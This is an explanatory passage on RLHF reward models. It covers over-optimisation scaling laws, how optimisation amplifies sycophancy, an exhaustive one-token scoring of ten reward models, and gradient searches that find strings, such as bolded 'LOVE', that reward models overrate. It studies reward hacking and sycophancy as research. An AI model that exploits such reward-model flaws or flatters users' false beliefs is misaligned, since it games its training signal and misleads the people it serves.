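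But raw log ratios are misleading for rare tokens. If a junk token has a probability of one in a billion in one model and one in a million in the other, the log ratio is 6.9, although both models will almost never write it. A word whose probability rises from 30% to 60% has a log ratio of only 0.69. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities, which gives the common word a score of 0.31 and the junk token about 0.000003. They tested the weighted score by fine-tuning a small Gemma model to favour ten words about authority, and it recovered those words better than any alternative they tried.

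### When a higher score means a worse answer

The reward is only an estimate of what people want, so searching for answers with very high rewards also turns up answers that the reward model overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first careful measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022).

Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they let InstructGPT's reward model, with 6 billion parameters, stand in for people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. On those labels they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised a policy against a proxy while tracking both scores. The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed at first, levelled off and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and with a and b as constants that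 depend on the proxy, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-N: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

The best-of-N curve is a parabola that peaks at d = a/(2b), and at twice that distance all the improvement is gone. Gao and colleagues chose this form using data up to N = 1,000, then checked its predictions up to N = 60,000. Larger proxies could be optimized further before the gold score fell. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Larger policies gained less from optimization, but their gold scores peaked at nearly the same distance.

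Random error in the proxy can't fully explain the fall. If a proxy equals the true reward plus independent, bell-shaped noise, then selecting for the proxy partly selects for noise. But even if the noise varies as much as the true reward, each extra point of proxy score still brings half a point of true reward. For the true reward to fall, the errors must be worse among extreme answers than among ordinary ones, or the policy must be finding flaws in the proxy that typical answers don't expose. Lambert draws a related distinction between over-optimisation and overfitting. An over-optimised policy earns higher scores even on new prompts, but the score no longer tracks what users want.

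The KL penalty didn't raise the peak in these experiments. It made training settle at an earlier point on the same curve, much like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warned that this result could depend on their settings. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N for the same improvement, so knowing a safe KL value for one method is little help in choosing one for the other.

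*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in DPO and related methods, so removing the separate reward model doesn't remove the problem. It fitted the reinforcement learning curve to these methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the pattern is remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes.

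What the 2022 curves lacked was a clear rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their theoretical model, M comparisons can provide information about at most 2M answers, and the best of n draws from a bell curve lies only about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average. From this they prove that the true gain can't exceed

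σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true quality among answers, K is the KL budget, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Raising K much above log(pM) brings no further guaranteed benefit and risks over-optimisation. Ten times as much data raises this threshold by only 2.3.

The experiments tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, and the tests couldn't distinguish it from √(log M) for that proxy. The trend held when noise reversed a third of the labels. The experiments clearly show that returns to data diminish very quickly. But they used a model as the judge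 and optimised by best-of-N or by reweighting sampled answers, so the rule still needs to be tested with human labels and actual policy training.

### Which behaviours grow

A falling gold score shows that something went wrong, but not what the policy started doing. Shapira and colleagues worked out a general answer. Let g be any measurable feature of an answer, such as its length, or 1 if it contains the word "love" and 0 if it doesn't. For the ideal solution, they prove that

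average of g after training − average of g before = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

where the covariance is over the reference model's own answers to the prompt. A behaviour becomes more common exactly when, among the answers the model already gives, it goes together with high exponential rewards. Raters needn't have wanted it, and it needn't cause the high score.

To apply this to sycophancy, suppose that answer B in the example agrees with a user's false belief, while A and C correct it. The covariance is 1.08 and Z is 3.78, so agreement should rise by 0.29, from 0.30 to 0.59, as in the table. For a yes-or-no behaviour, the change is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is how often the reference model already shows the behaviour, so the reward has little to amplify if that model almost never agrees with false beliefs.

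Under weak optimisation, whether agreement becomes more common depends only on whether agreeing answers have a higher mean reward than correcting ones. Under strong optimisation, a few extreme scores can reverse the direction. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and 5% score 5. Agreement has the higher mean, 1 against 0.25, and becomes more common under weak optimisation (β = 5). Under stronger optimisation (β = 1), it becomes less common because the few corrections that score 5 outweigh all the other answers. Best-of-N follows a similar rule, but weights each answer by its rank among the reference model's answers instead of the exponential of its reward.

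Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the chatbot's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with three open reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Part of the difference in scores may come from style, since the researchers used different instructions to produce the two sets and didn't control for length or tone.

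Their second experiment tested the prediction itself. They divided the prompts by whether agreement or correction had scored higher on average, then used the reward model for best-of-N selection among answers from a separate language model, which had no instruction to agree or to correct. As the covariance rule predicts, larger values of N made the selected answers more sycophantic on prompts where agreement had scored higher and less sycophantic where correction had. A version of that language model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the version it started from, but this is weaker evidence for the account than the best-of-N result because it comes from a single pair of models.

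## What happens when every possible one-word answer is scored?

A benchmark score depends on which pairs of answers the test's makers chose. In a 2025 study, Christian and colleagues avoided this dependence for single-token answers by testing all of them. They used a reward model to score every token in its vocabulary as the complete reply to one question, then ranked the tokens by score. The idea came loosely from software testing. In 2014, the programmer Bruce Dawson argued that people who write functions for a common number format can test every possible value, because there are only four billion. A vocabulary of 128,000 or 256,000 tokens is far smaller.

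### Scoring a whole vocabulary

The researchers gave the reward model the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" with each token in turn as the assistant's entire reply, and the model returned its usual single number. The question calls for a short answer and makes clear that the answer should be something good. The researchers then sorted the tokens by score, calling the highest-scoring ones optimal tokens and the lowest-scoring ones pessimal tokens. They call the method exhaustive token search.

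Scoring each answer takes a separate run of the reward model. Four of the ten models use Gemma's vocabulary and six use Llama's, so scoring every one-token answer to a single question takes about 1.8 million runs across all ten. Scoring every two-token answer would take more than 16 billion runs for a single Llama-based model and over 65 billion for a Gemma-based one, so the exhaustive test is limited to one-token answers.

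Many of the scored tokens are words in other languages, scraps of code or control tokens, because the vocabularies contain these as well as English words. Many words appear several times, because a token that starts with a space is different from the same letters without one, and "love", "Love" and "LOVE" are also separate tokens.

A more conventional approach is to look at the probabilities that a finished chatbot gives to each possible next token. Christian and colleagues tried this and found common words such as "The" and "A" high on the lists, though they acknowledge that other prompts might have worked better. A language model rates a token as the beginning of a reply, where "The" works well, while the reward model in this test rates it as the whole reply, where "The" is useless. In Gemma models that had only been pretrained, "God", "Pizza" and "Chocolate" also ranked near the top, but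 they did not in the reward models.

The method needs no sampling, so the result doesn't depend on which answers a language model happened to write or how randomly it was set to write. The answer at the top of the list has the highest score of any one-token answer.

### Two models from one developer

The most striking comparison is between two small models from a developer that publishes as Ray2333. GRM-Gemma2-2B started from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, and GRM-Llama3.2-3B started from a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. Christian and colleagues note in their 2026 follow-up that both learned from the same preference data. The developer trained this series first on a mixture of about 632,000 preference pairs and then on a smaller open dataset from the company Skywork.

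The Llama-based model does well on RewardBench, the usual test. The developer's model card on Hugging Face, *GRM Llama3 8B rewardmodel ft*, lists an average score of 90.9. A Hugging Face card for the version before the second stage lists 85.8.

These are the eight highest-scoring words in each model, with different spellings of a word counted once:

| Gemma-based model | Score | Llama-based model | Score |
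|---|---|---|---|
| LOVE | 4.59 | freedom | 3.36 |
| felicity | 4.47 | LOVE | 3.25 |
| sonder | 4.22 | LIFE | 3.20 |
| Wonder | 4.19 | CONNECTION | 2.97 |
| HOPE | 4.16 | imagination | 2.84 |
| bliss | 3.92 | Opportunity | 2.64 |
| JOY | 3.92 | UNITY | 2.44 |
| miraculous | 3.88 | loyalty | 2.36 |

The writer John Koenig coined "sonder" in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid and complicated as one's own. Christian and colleagues read the Gemma-based list as emotional and interdependent, and the Llama-based one, with its "freedom", "opportunity" and "discovery", as more individualistic and active. That reading leaves out "CONNECTION", "UNITY" and "loyalty", which are also on the Llama-based list.

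Scores can't be compared between the two models, but within one model the Bradley-Terry rule turns any gap into a predicted preference. For the Llama-based model it gives:

| Comparison | Gap | Predicted preference for the first |
|---|---|---|
| "freedom" over "love" | 1.08 | 75% |
| "freedom" over "LOVE" | 0.11 | 53% |
| "LOVE" over "love" | 0.97 | 72% |
| ".life" over "love" | 0.72 | 67% |

Writing "love" in capitals removes nearly all of the gap in the first row, where the scores imply that three people in four would choose "freedom" over "love". The scores also imply that 72% of people would prefer "LOVE" to "love", and that two-thirds would prefer ".life", with a full stop in front as in a line of code, to "love". Nobody collected human choices between these answers, so the percentages come only from the scores. They show that the form of a one-word answer can affect its score about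 as much as its meaning does. The Gemma-based model is less sensitive to form here, and its scores imply only a 56% preference for the capitals.

Small differences in rank mean little. The Gemma-based model puts "miraculous" above "miracle", although only the noun is a grammatical answer, and Christian and colleagues take this as a sign that emotional content outweighs grammar. But the scores differ by only 0.016, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 50.4% for "miraculous". Published scores in that range are multiples of 1/64, as low-precision arithmetic would produce, so the two words are a single step apart. It is safer to conclude that the model hardly distinguishes the noun from the adjective. The 2026 follow-up by Christian and colleagues supports this, as they found similar patterns with and without adjectives and verbs among the answers and concluded that reward models aren't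 sensitive to this kind of grammar.

"Freedom" also looks less typical of Llama in the full lists for all ten models. Seven models put "LOVE" first, one puts "Love" first and one puts "LIFE" first. Only GRM-Llama3.2-3B starts with "freedom". The same developer's larger Llama-based model, GRM-Llama3-8B, ranks "LOVE" first, the control token that marks the end of a text second and "subjective" third. Its top twenty also include "InterruptedException", the name of an error in the Java programming language. The contrast between the two small models is real, but it is the most extreme example in the set, and one pair is not enough to establish a difference between base models.

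### The bottoms of the two lists

The lowest-scoring tokens of the Gemma-based model are mostly about violence and crime ("massacres", "murderers", "Hitler", "ransomware"), along with slurs and profanity. "Pathologist" is also among them. The lowest-scoring tokens of the Llama-based model are mostly stray program code, such as ".assertFalse" in last place, ".startswith", ".setText" and long rows of the symbols that programmers use to set off comments. Both sets also contain ordinary words for minority groups.

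Christian and colleagues suggest that harmlessness training, in which raters reject offensive or dangerous answers, strongly influenced the Gemma-based list, while helpfulness training, in which they reject useless ones, had more influence on the Llama-based list. This explanation fits poorly with the models' shared training data. If both models were trained on the same preference pairs, they received the same mix of harmlessness and helpfulness training, so the difference in which bad answers they penalize must come from something else, and the base models are an obvious candidate.

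Part of the contrast comes from the models' different vocabularies. For example, ".assertFalse" is not among the tokens that Llama and Gemma share, so it cannot appear in both lists. Restricting both rankings to shared tokens makes the lists more alike. Roughly half of the Llama-based model's lowest twenty tokens are then ordinary words, mostly about violence, disease or identity, and most of the rest are punctuation from code.

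Other models give their lowest scores to different kinds of words. QRM-Gemma-2-27B, second on the leaderboard at the time, gives some of its lowest scores to "airlines", "semesters" and "glanced". The lowest-scoring tokens for QRM-Llama3.1-8B include the Persian words for "countries" and "skin". A low score is reasonable for a foreign word given in answer to an English question, but it isn't obvious why the Persian word for "skin" should score lower than a broken piece of code.

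### How the scores are spread

The ten models also differ in the numbers they use. The table gives each model's leaderboard rank in January 2025 and describes its scores for the tokens that both vocabularies contain:

| Reward model | Base | Parameters | Rank | Mean | Variance | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | Gemma 2 | 27B | 2 | 1.88 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | Gemma 2 | 27B | 3 | −9.27 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
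| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Gemma 2 | 27B | 5 | −30.42 | 11.99 | 0.88 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Llama 3.1 | 8B | 10 | −18.70 | 5.72 | 1.12 |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | Llama 3.1 | 8B | 11 | 16.61 | 9.56 | 1.13 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Llama 3.1 | 8B | 12 | −0.14 | 0.03 | 1.76 |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | Llama 3 | 8B | 17 | −14.24 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | Llama 3.2 | 3B | 19 | −6.78 | 2.60 | 1.67 |
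| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | Llama 3 | 8B | 20 | 0.03 | below 0.001 | 1.06 |
| GRM-Gemma2-2B | Gemma 2 | 2B | 31 | −5.28 | 1.96 | 1.46 |

The reward models' mean scores range from −30 to nearly 17, and the means for two versions of the same 27-billion-parameter Skywork model differ by 21 points. These differences have no effect on training because the zero point is arbitrary.

The variances matter more. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is about 3.5 for the older Skywork Gemma model and less than 0.032 for ArmoRM, more than a hundred times smaller. The same β would therefore have very different effects with these two models. At β = 1, if one answer scored two standard deviations above another, its odds relative to the other would be multiplied by about 1,000 under the Skywork model and by less than 1.07 under ArmoRM. Some of this difference is by design, since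 ArmoRM learned from ratings and not only from comparisons, and a developer would adjust β to suit the reward model. But swapping one reward model for another and leaving the other settings alone changes how strongly training favors some answers over others, as well as which answers it favors.

All ten distributions have positive skew, meaning the tail of high scores is longer than the tail of low scores. In GRM-Llama3.2-3B, "freedom" scores 6.3 standard deviations above the mean, while the lowest-scoring token is only 2.9 below it. For GRM-Gemma2-2B, the figures are 7.1 above and 3.1 below. The newer Skywork Gemma model's distribution is close to symmetrical, with a skewness of 0.07.

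Christian and colleagues observe that this shape may suit RLHF, where high scores have the most influence. A simpler reason to expect it is that almost all tokens in a vocabulary are bad answers to the question and a few hundred are good, so even a perfect reward model would produce a long upper tail. The skew by itself is not a sign of a fault, but it leaves open whether the models distinguish properly between bad answers and terrible ones.

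### How far the models agree

Christian and colleagues compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the probability that two reward models put a random pair of tokens in the same order minus the probability that they put them in opposite orders. Every pair of models had a positive tau for the "greatest thing" question, but the values varied a lot. The results were similar with two other measures of agreement, one of which gives extra weight to the top of the list.

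A related test shows how much the models disagree. The researchers took about 7,500 things, people and concepts from a website where visitors vote on them, and used the same ten models to score each as an answer to which single one is the greatest ever. The average tau between two models was 0.55, so, leaving ties aside, two models would order a random pair of items the same way about 78% of the time. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first. The top item was "Compassion" for QRM-Gemma-2-27B, "Imagination" for the older Skywork Gemma model, "Sports bra" for GRM-Llama3-8B, and *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a 1979 book about minds and mathematics, for ArmoRM.

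Benchmark accuracy would not have shown someone choosing between these models that one of them rates a sports bra above everything else on the list. Christian and colleagues conclude that reward models with similar objectives aren't interchangeable. The evidence for this is strong because it requires only the scores and no theory about where they came from.

### What predicts agreement

To see why some pairs of reward models agree more than others, the researchers first drew a map that places models close together if they rank the answers similarly. Models of similar size, from the same developer or on the same base model tended to cluster. But these traits overlap. For example, the three top-ranked models in the study all have 27 billion parameters and use Gemma 2, and two come from Skywork.

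To separate the influences, the researchers borrowed a technique from neuroscience called representational similarity analysis. Ten models make 45 pairs. For each pair, they recorded the tau between the two rankings and four measures of likeness:

- whether the two models share a base (1 or 0)
- whether they share a developer (1 or 0)
- how close they are in size, as 1/(1 + the difference in billions of parameters)
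- how close they are on the leaderboard, as 1/(1 + the difference in rank)

They then used regression to find the weighted sum of these four measures that best predicts tau. Each measure alone predicted agreement. With all four together, closeness on the leaderboard accounted for almost all of the predictive power (p < .0001), the base model was borderline (p < .10), and the other two were no longer significant. The best-fitting version kept only leaderboard closeness (weight 0.69) and the base model (weight 0.05), and explained 80% of the variation in agreement (R² = .80).

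Sharing a base model raised the predicted tau by 0.05, while being next to each other on the leaderboard instead of ten places apart raised it by about 0.28. Christian and colleagues find the leaderboard effect unsurprising, since the leaderboard measures how well every model fits the same external standard. They infer that the choice of base model has an additional effect, and that reward models inherit quirks from pretraining.

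The regression only weakly supports that last claim. A p-value under .10 doesn't meet the usual threshold of .05, and each model appears in nine of the 45 pairs, so the pairs aren't independent and ordinary p-values exaggerate the certainty. In the follow-up, Christian and colleagues estimate a larger influence for the base model, attributing over a quarter of the variance to it (R² = .27), but this figure doesn't account for the leaderboard.

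The leaderboard's dominance may be partly an artefact. The researchers report flattening the matrix of correlations into a list, but don't say whether they first removed the ten cells that compare a model with itself. In those cells, tau and all four measures of likeness equal 1. Leaderboard closeness is the only measure that never equals 1 in any other cell, so if those cells stayed in, it had an unfair advantage over the base model. With ten models whose traits overlap this much, the better test is to train reward models on different bases with everything else held fixed, as the 2026 study later did.

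### Is a one-word answer a fair test?

Reward models learn mostly from pairs of full-length answers, so a single token is an unusual input. Preference data contains little or no information about whether ".startsWith" is better than ".setText" as a complete reply, so the scores of such tokens may reveal nothing about how the model would score a paragraph. This objection is weaker for tokens at the top of the list than for those at the bottom, because the question calls for one word, "Love" is a sensible reply to it, and real users do ask for one-word answers. Christian and colleagues acknowledge that restricting answers to one token strongly limits what can be learned from the scores.

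A second difficulty is that a language model would almost never produce most of these tokens, including the last-placed ".assertFalse", so their scores hardly affect its training. The order of plausible answers, such as "love", "freedom", "life" and "happiness", could matter, but these are a tiny fraction of the ranking. A correlation over the whole vocabulary gives a pair of code fragments as much weight as the pair "love" and "freedom".

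Differences between tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens, complicate comparisons of the two families. "Felicity" and "sonder" are single tokens for Gemma but not for Llama, so they could not appear in the Llama-based models' rankings. Comparing only shared tokens, as the researchers did for the score distributions, is fair but leaves out much of the vocabulary. In the follow-up, a ranking of the tokens common to Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 has 85,517 entries, about two-thirds of Llama's vocabulary but only one-third of Gemma's.

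The wording of a single question could also have produced the result by chance. The 2025 study used two further versions, asking for the "best" and the "worst" thing. In the follow-up, Christian and colleagues extended this to 54 questions. They made 27 positive questions by combining three adjectives ("best", "greatest" and "most good"), three endings ("ever", "of all time" and "in the world") and three ways of asking for one word, and built 27 negative ones the same way. They scored the same ten reward models on lists of words about human values, and the differences between Llama-based and Gemma-based models remained. This is good evidence that the result was not an accident of phrasing. But all 54 questions are about the best or worst thing there is. The follow-up did not test requests for advice, explanations or facts, and few questions of that sort have one-token answers.

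### Searching for longer answers

Nobody can score every long answer, but researchers can search for ones with extreme scores. Christian and colleagues adapted a method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient for this. It begins with any string of tokens, such as a row of x's. The gradient, which training also uses to adjust parameters, indicates which token swaps are likely to move the score in the desired direction. The program tries some of those swaps and repeats the process. It only replaces tokens, so the answer stays the same length. The researchers also had to modify the method for very short strings, where the original tends to keep returning to the same candidates.

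The search used the Gemma-based reward model GRM-Gemma2-2B. For the "greatest thing" question, the best three-token results reported were "LIFE" with asterisks in front of it, at 9.45, and "LOVE" between two pairs of asterisks, at 9.05. Chatbots use pairs of asterisks to mark bold type. For the "worst thing" question, high-scoring results included "regret", at 4.56, and "despair", at 3.40, also with asterisks. The lowest scores went to strings of code, sometimes combined with a word for a religious group.

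With longer strings, and without the request for one word, the highest score was 9.68, for a jumble of praise that included the phrases "authentic Love" and "Keep it imperfections beautiful". Another search started from the sensible reply that there is no objectively best thing and ended at 9.34 with an ungrammatical string, still about the matter being subjective. Replies of this type also scored well when the prompt asked for the worst thing. Emoji were common among the high-scoring strings. The lowest-scoring long strings, at about −16 and −17, were code fragments.

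The extremes are of the same kind as before, with love, life and joy at one end and code at the other. The large effect of asterisks is new. Using them to put "LOVE" in bold raised its score from 4.59 to 9.05, a gap that implies 99% of people would prefer the bold version. Only 0.7 points separate "LOVE" from "miracle", which is more than twenty places down the list of single tokens. For this model, formatting can affect the score several times as much as the choice between the best words. The single-token search couldn't have found this because it tests each token alone.

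The search over longer answers is more limited than the exhaustive search of single tokens. It may miss the highest score, its results depend on the starting string, and the researchers report only a handful of runs on one small model. It also looks for the strangest answers that a reward model scores highly, which a chatbot would not normally write. In the follow-up, Christian and colleagues describe the search as preliminary evidence that the single-token findings extend to longer answers, which seems about right. In 2025 they had noted that they did not formally test their other main findings, such as the comparison with human rankings, on longer answers.

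### From a ranking to a trained model

Neither search involved training a policy. Christian and colleagues acknowledge that they studied reward models outside their normal use, and that it remains unclear how the scores interact with the pretrained model and the KL penalty during RLHF. They also note that developers document their training data poorly, which makes it hard to trace a score to a decision somebody made. And because a reward model combines many people's preferences about several goals, no one can say exactly what its ideal ranking would be.

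Under the exponential formula for RLHF, the effect of a score gap depends on β and on the original language model's probabilities. Suppose a language model answers the question with "love" nine times for every time it answers "freedom", and a developer trains it with GRM-Llama3.2-3B, which scores "freedom" 1.08 points higher. At β = 1, that gap multiplies the odds of "freedom" over "love" by 2.9, so its share of those answers rises from 10% to 25%. At β = 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 48,000, and the ideal policy would practically never say "love". Although "sonder" is the third-highest word on the Gemma-based model's list, it scores 0.38 points below "LOVE", so training with that model would make it rarer relative to "LOVE" at any β.

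## Does the wording of the question or the commonness of a word change the score?

A reward model should score pleasant words highly as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, and unpleasant words highly as answers to one about the worst. Christian and colleagues checked this by giving their ten reward models two more questions, with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest". To measure how pleasant each word is, they used two word lists that human experts compiled and psychologists often use. The Bing list labels words as positive or negative, and AFINN-111 rates them from −5 (most negative) to 5 (most positive).

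### Finer distinctions among positive words

Under "greatest", positive words scored higher than negative ones, as they should. The researchers fitted separate straight lines for positive and negative words, relating each word's score to its AFINN rating. The slope was steeper for positive words in eight of the ten models, and the average difference was statistically significant (p < .05). In those eight, scores differed more between mildly good and very good words than between mildly bad and very bad ones. Under "best", nine of the ten models had a steeper slope for positive words.

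When the question asked for the "worst", negative words scored higher, and on average their slope was steeper. But only five of the ten models showed this reversal. Christian and colleagues conclude that the models' sensitivity depends on how the question is framed. The five-of-ten count supports that conclusion much less than the average does, and the average may depend heavily on a few models because the ten use such different score scales.

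The result for the positive questions is not a fault in itself, because "massacre" and "headache" are both useless as names for the greatest thing ever, and a good judge has little reason to score them differently. Asked for the worst thing ever, though, a good judge should score "massacre" far above "headache", yet half the models did not become more sensitive to negative words than to positive ones. Christian and colleagues suggest a possible reason, which is that reward models may mark down negative content even when the question calls for it. In their search for longer answers, the best answers to the "worst" question scored lower than the best answers to the other two. That comparison is weak evidence, since scores for different prompts can have different zero points.

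### Why "best" is not the opposite of "worst"

Christian and colleagues found that a plot of tokens' scores on the "best" question against their scores on the "worst" question is shaped roughly like a funnel. Many tokens score badly on both questions, some score well on only one, and a few score well on both, including "sonder", "depends" and "impossible". If "worst" simply reversed "best", the plot would show a falling line, because the tokens that scored highest on one question would score lowest on the other.

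The researchers infer that reward models may score answers along more than one dimension. Adding a token's scores on the two questions shows how acceptable it is as an answer to either one. Fragments of code, for example, score low on both. The difference between the scores shows whether the token names something good or bad.

Some words in the thin tail are evasive answers. When the prompt asks for the "greatest" thing ever, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 ranks "disputed" third and "opinion" fourth, both above "happiness". "Depends" and "Unsure" are also in its top twenty. A user who asked for one word probably wanted a suggestion, though a thoughtful person might well say that the greatest thing ever is a matter of opinion.

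Christian and colleagues looked for the same tail in Google's Gemma language models by adding each token's log-probabilities under "best" and "worst". They report that flexible answers such as "Depends" did not rank highest. Their lists are less clear-cut, since "Depends" is 16th for the largest instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model and "Impossible" is 10th for the next largest. Neither word is in the top twenty for any Gemma model that was only pretrained. Models may therefore learn to hedge from being trained as assistants, and not only from reward models.

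### Would it help to ask raters which answer is worse?

Christian and colleagues compare the framing result with an experiment by Shafir, Simonson and Tversky. People considered two holidays, one with strong attractions and strong drawbacks, such as a dream destination that is expensive and far away, and one that was unremarkable in both respects. They tended to pick the exciting holiday when they had to choose one, but also tended to cancel it when they had to cancel one. People seem to pay more attention to merits when choosing and to faults when rejecting.

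The comparison is only approximate. The two majorities contradict each other because the holidays stayed the same and only the task changed. But "What is the best thing ever?" and "What is the worst thing ever?" have different correct answers, so a reward model can rank words differently for each without being inconsistent.

Based on this parallel, the researchers suggest that asking raters which of two answers is better, as developers usually do, may leave the reward model less sensitive to differences among bad answers. This matters if the aim is to prevent harm. But when there are only two answers, choosing the better one also identifies the worse one, so the Bradley-Terry loss is identical for "A is better" and "B is worse". Changing the question therefore has no effect unless it changes which answer raters consider better.

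The wording of the question put to raters could change the score if raters behave like the holidaymakers. Suppose answer A is vivid and detailed but includes a risky tip, while answer B is dull and safe. If raters are asked which answer is better and 60% pick A, a reward model that fits those labels puts A 0.41 points above B. If they are asked which is worse and 55% pick A, the model puts A 0.20 points below B. The study changed only the question given to the reward model, so it did not test whether this happens.

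Other research suggests that raters' answers could shift. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) review decades of evidence that people often construct preferences on the spot, and that they may choose one option over another yet rate the other higher. When they removed the least consistent raters from two human feedback datasets, the majority verdict on harm reversed for 18.6% of prompts. They accept that preferences are probably stable when one answer is clearly better. *Who Gets What, According to Whom?* (2021), a survey about who should receive services, found less effect from wording. Prompting people to think about fairness, or about reward or punishment, significantly changed their choices in only three of eight combinations of setting and prompt.

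Rater instructions can also direct attention to faults without asking which answer is worse. *HelpSteer3-Preference* tells raters to mark an answer as "much better" if it is entirely correct and the other contains a major mistake. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) lets raters say that neither response is valid, which a choice between two answers cannot record. A direct test would randomly assign raters to be asked either which answer is better or which is worse, train a reward model on each set of labels, and compare the gap in each model's scores between mildly and seriously harmful answers.

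### Do common words score higher?

Christian and colleagues also tested whether more common English words get higher scores. They used the logarithm of each word's frequency, taken from a reference work based on the British National Corpus, a large collection of written and spoken English. Common words tended to score higher under all three questions.

That could happen even if a reward model ignored frequency, because positive words are more common in English than negative ones. Under "best", a model that rewards only positive words would therefore also appear to reward common ones. Under "worst", the same imbalance works in the opposite direction and could hide a real effect of frequency. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis while holding each word's sentiment rating constant. The table shows how many of the ten models had a significant positive link between frequency and score:

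| Question | Before the control | After the control |
|---|---|---|
| "best" | 10 | 2 |
| "greatest" | 8 | 5 |
| "worst" | 7 | 8 |

For the two positive questions, much of the apparent preference for common words may have been a preference for positive ones. For "worst", the link between commonness and score held up and appeared in slightly more models. Christian and colleagues correctly emphasise that the control did not abolish the effect, but under "best" it is hard to find in most of the models. Such counts are also fragile, because a small change in a slope can move it across the threshold for significance. "Best" and "greatest" mean nearly the same thing and produced very similar scores, yet the effect was counted in two models for one and five for the other.

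Christian and colleagues compare the pattern with the mere-exposure effect in psychology, in which people like things more as they encounter them more often. A reward model's base model has processed common words far more often than rare ones, and they suspect that this exposure partly carries over into the scores. They find the result surprising because a reward model is supposed to add information about quality that word frequencies do not contain.

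The control does not rule out a more ordinary explanation, which is that common nouns often name important things. "War" and "death" are better answers to the "worst" question than most rare words with equally negative ratings, so a sensible judge would also favour common words to some extent. The preference is also only a tendency, since the small Gemma-based model ranks the uncommon words "felicity" and "sonder" near the top.

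### Do people prefer typical text?

Human raters may also favour familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and argue that it helps explain why trained chatbots give such uniform answers. They measure typicality by the probability that a pretrained language model assigns to an answer given the prompt. This differs from word frequency, since "the" is among the most common words in English but a very improbable answer to a question about the greatest thing ever.

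They assume that the reward people's choices imply has two main parts:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y|x)

Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness and α is the extra weight that raters give to typical text. To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and checked whether the more typical answer had the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 using one large pretrained model to measure typicality, and at 0.65 using another. Raters would judge an answer one standard deviation more typical than the other to be more helpful about 59% of the time.

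This is good evidence that typical answers get higher ratings, but weaker evidence that raters like typicality for its own sake. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, coherence or completeness, and a clearer answer is often more predictable. Length could also matter, because raters often favour longer answers, and these can look more typical on average since their later words have more context to predict them. The regression on the matched pairs had typicality as its only predictor, so it did not adjust for these differences.

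*Verbalized Sampling* also reports that, across four datasets, five pretrained models gave a higher probability to the answer labeled as preferred in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. The comparison did not match the answers for quality, and GPT-4 rather than people supplied the labels for one dataset.

### From typical ratings to uniform answers

If a reward contains this typicality term, the exponential solution for RLHF becomes

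π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Training then increases the ratio between the probabilities of two equally useful answers. Suppose the original model gives one word twice as often as another equally good one, and α is 0.57. At β = 1, the ratio rises from 2 to about 3. At β = 0.1, it rises to about 104, so the model almost never gives the second word.

These numbers exaggerate the effect for full-length answers. The formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, but Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token. For two answers of 200 tokens each, an α of 0.57 per token is equivalent to a weight of about 0.003 on the whole log-probability, so at β = 0.1, γ is 1.03 instead of 6.7. Typicality can still decide between equally good long answers, but its effect is much smaller than in the one-word example.

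A later experiment suggests that much of the change happens before preference training. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) followed two families of 7-billion-parameter language models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through instruction tuning and then DPO. They had each version write short stories and measured how predictable the stories were to a pretrained model from the other family. Instruction tuning, which uses no preference pairs, made OLMo-2's stories 9.2% less surprising per token and Zephyr's 24.9% less. After DPO, the reductions from the original level were slightly smaller, at 7.0% and 24.0%. Preference training did have some effect, since the stories became still more predictable to each family's own trained model after DPO.

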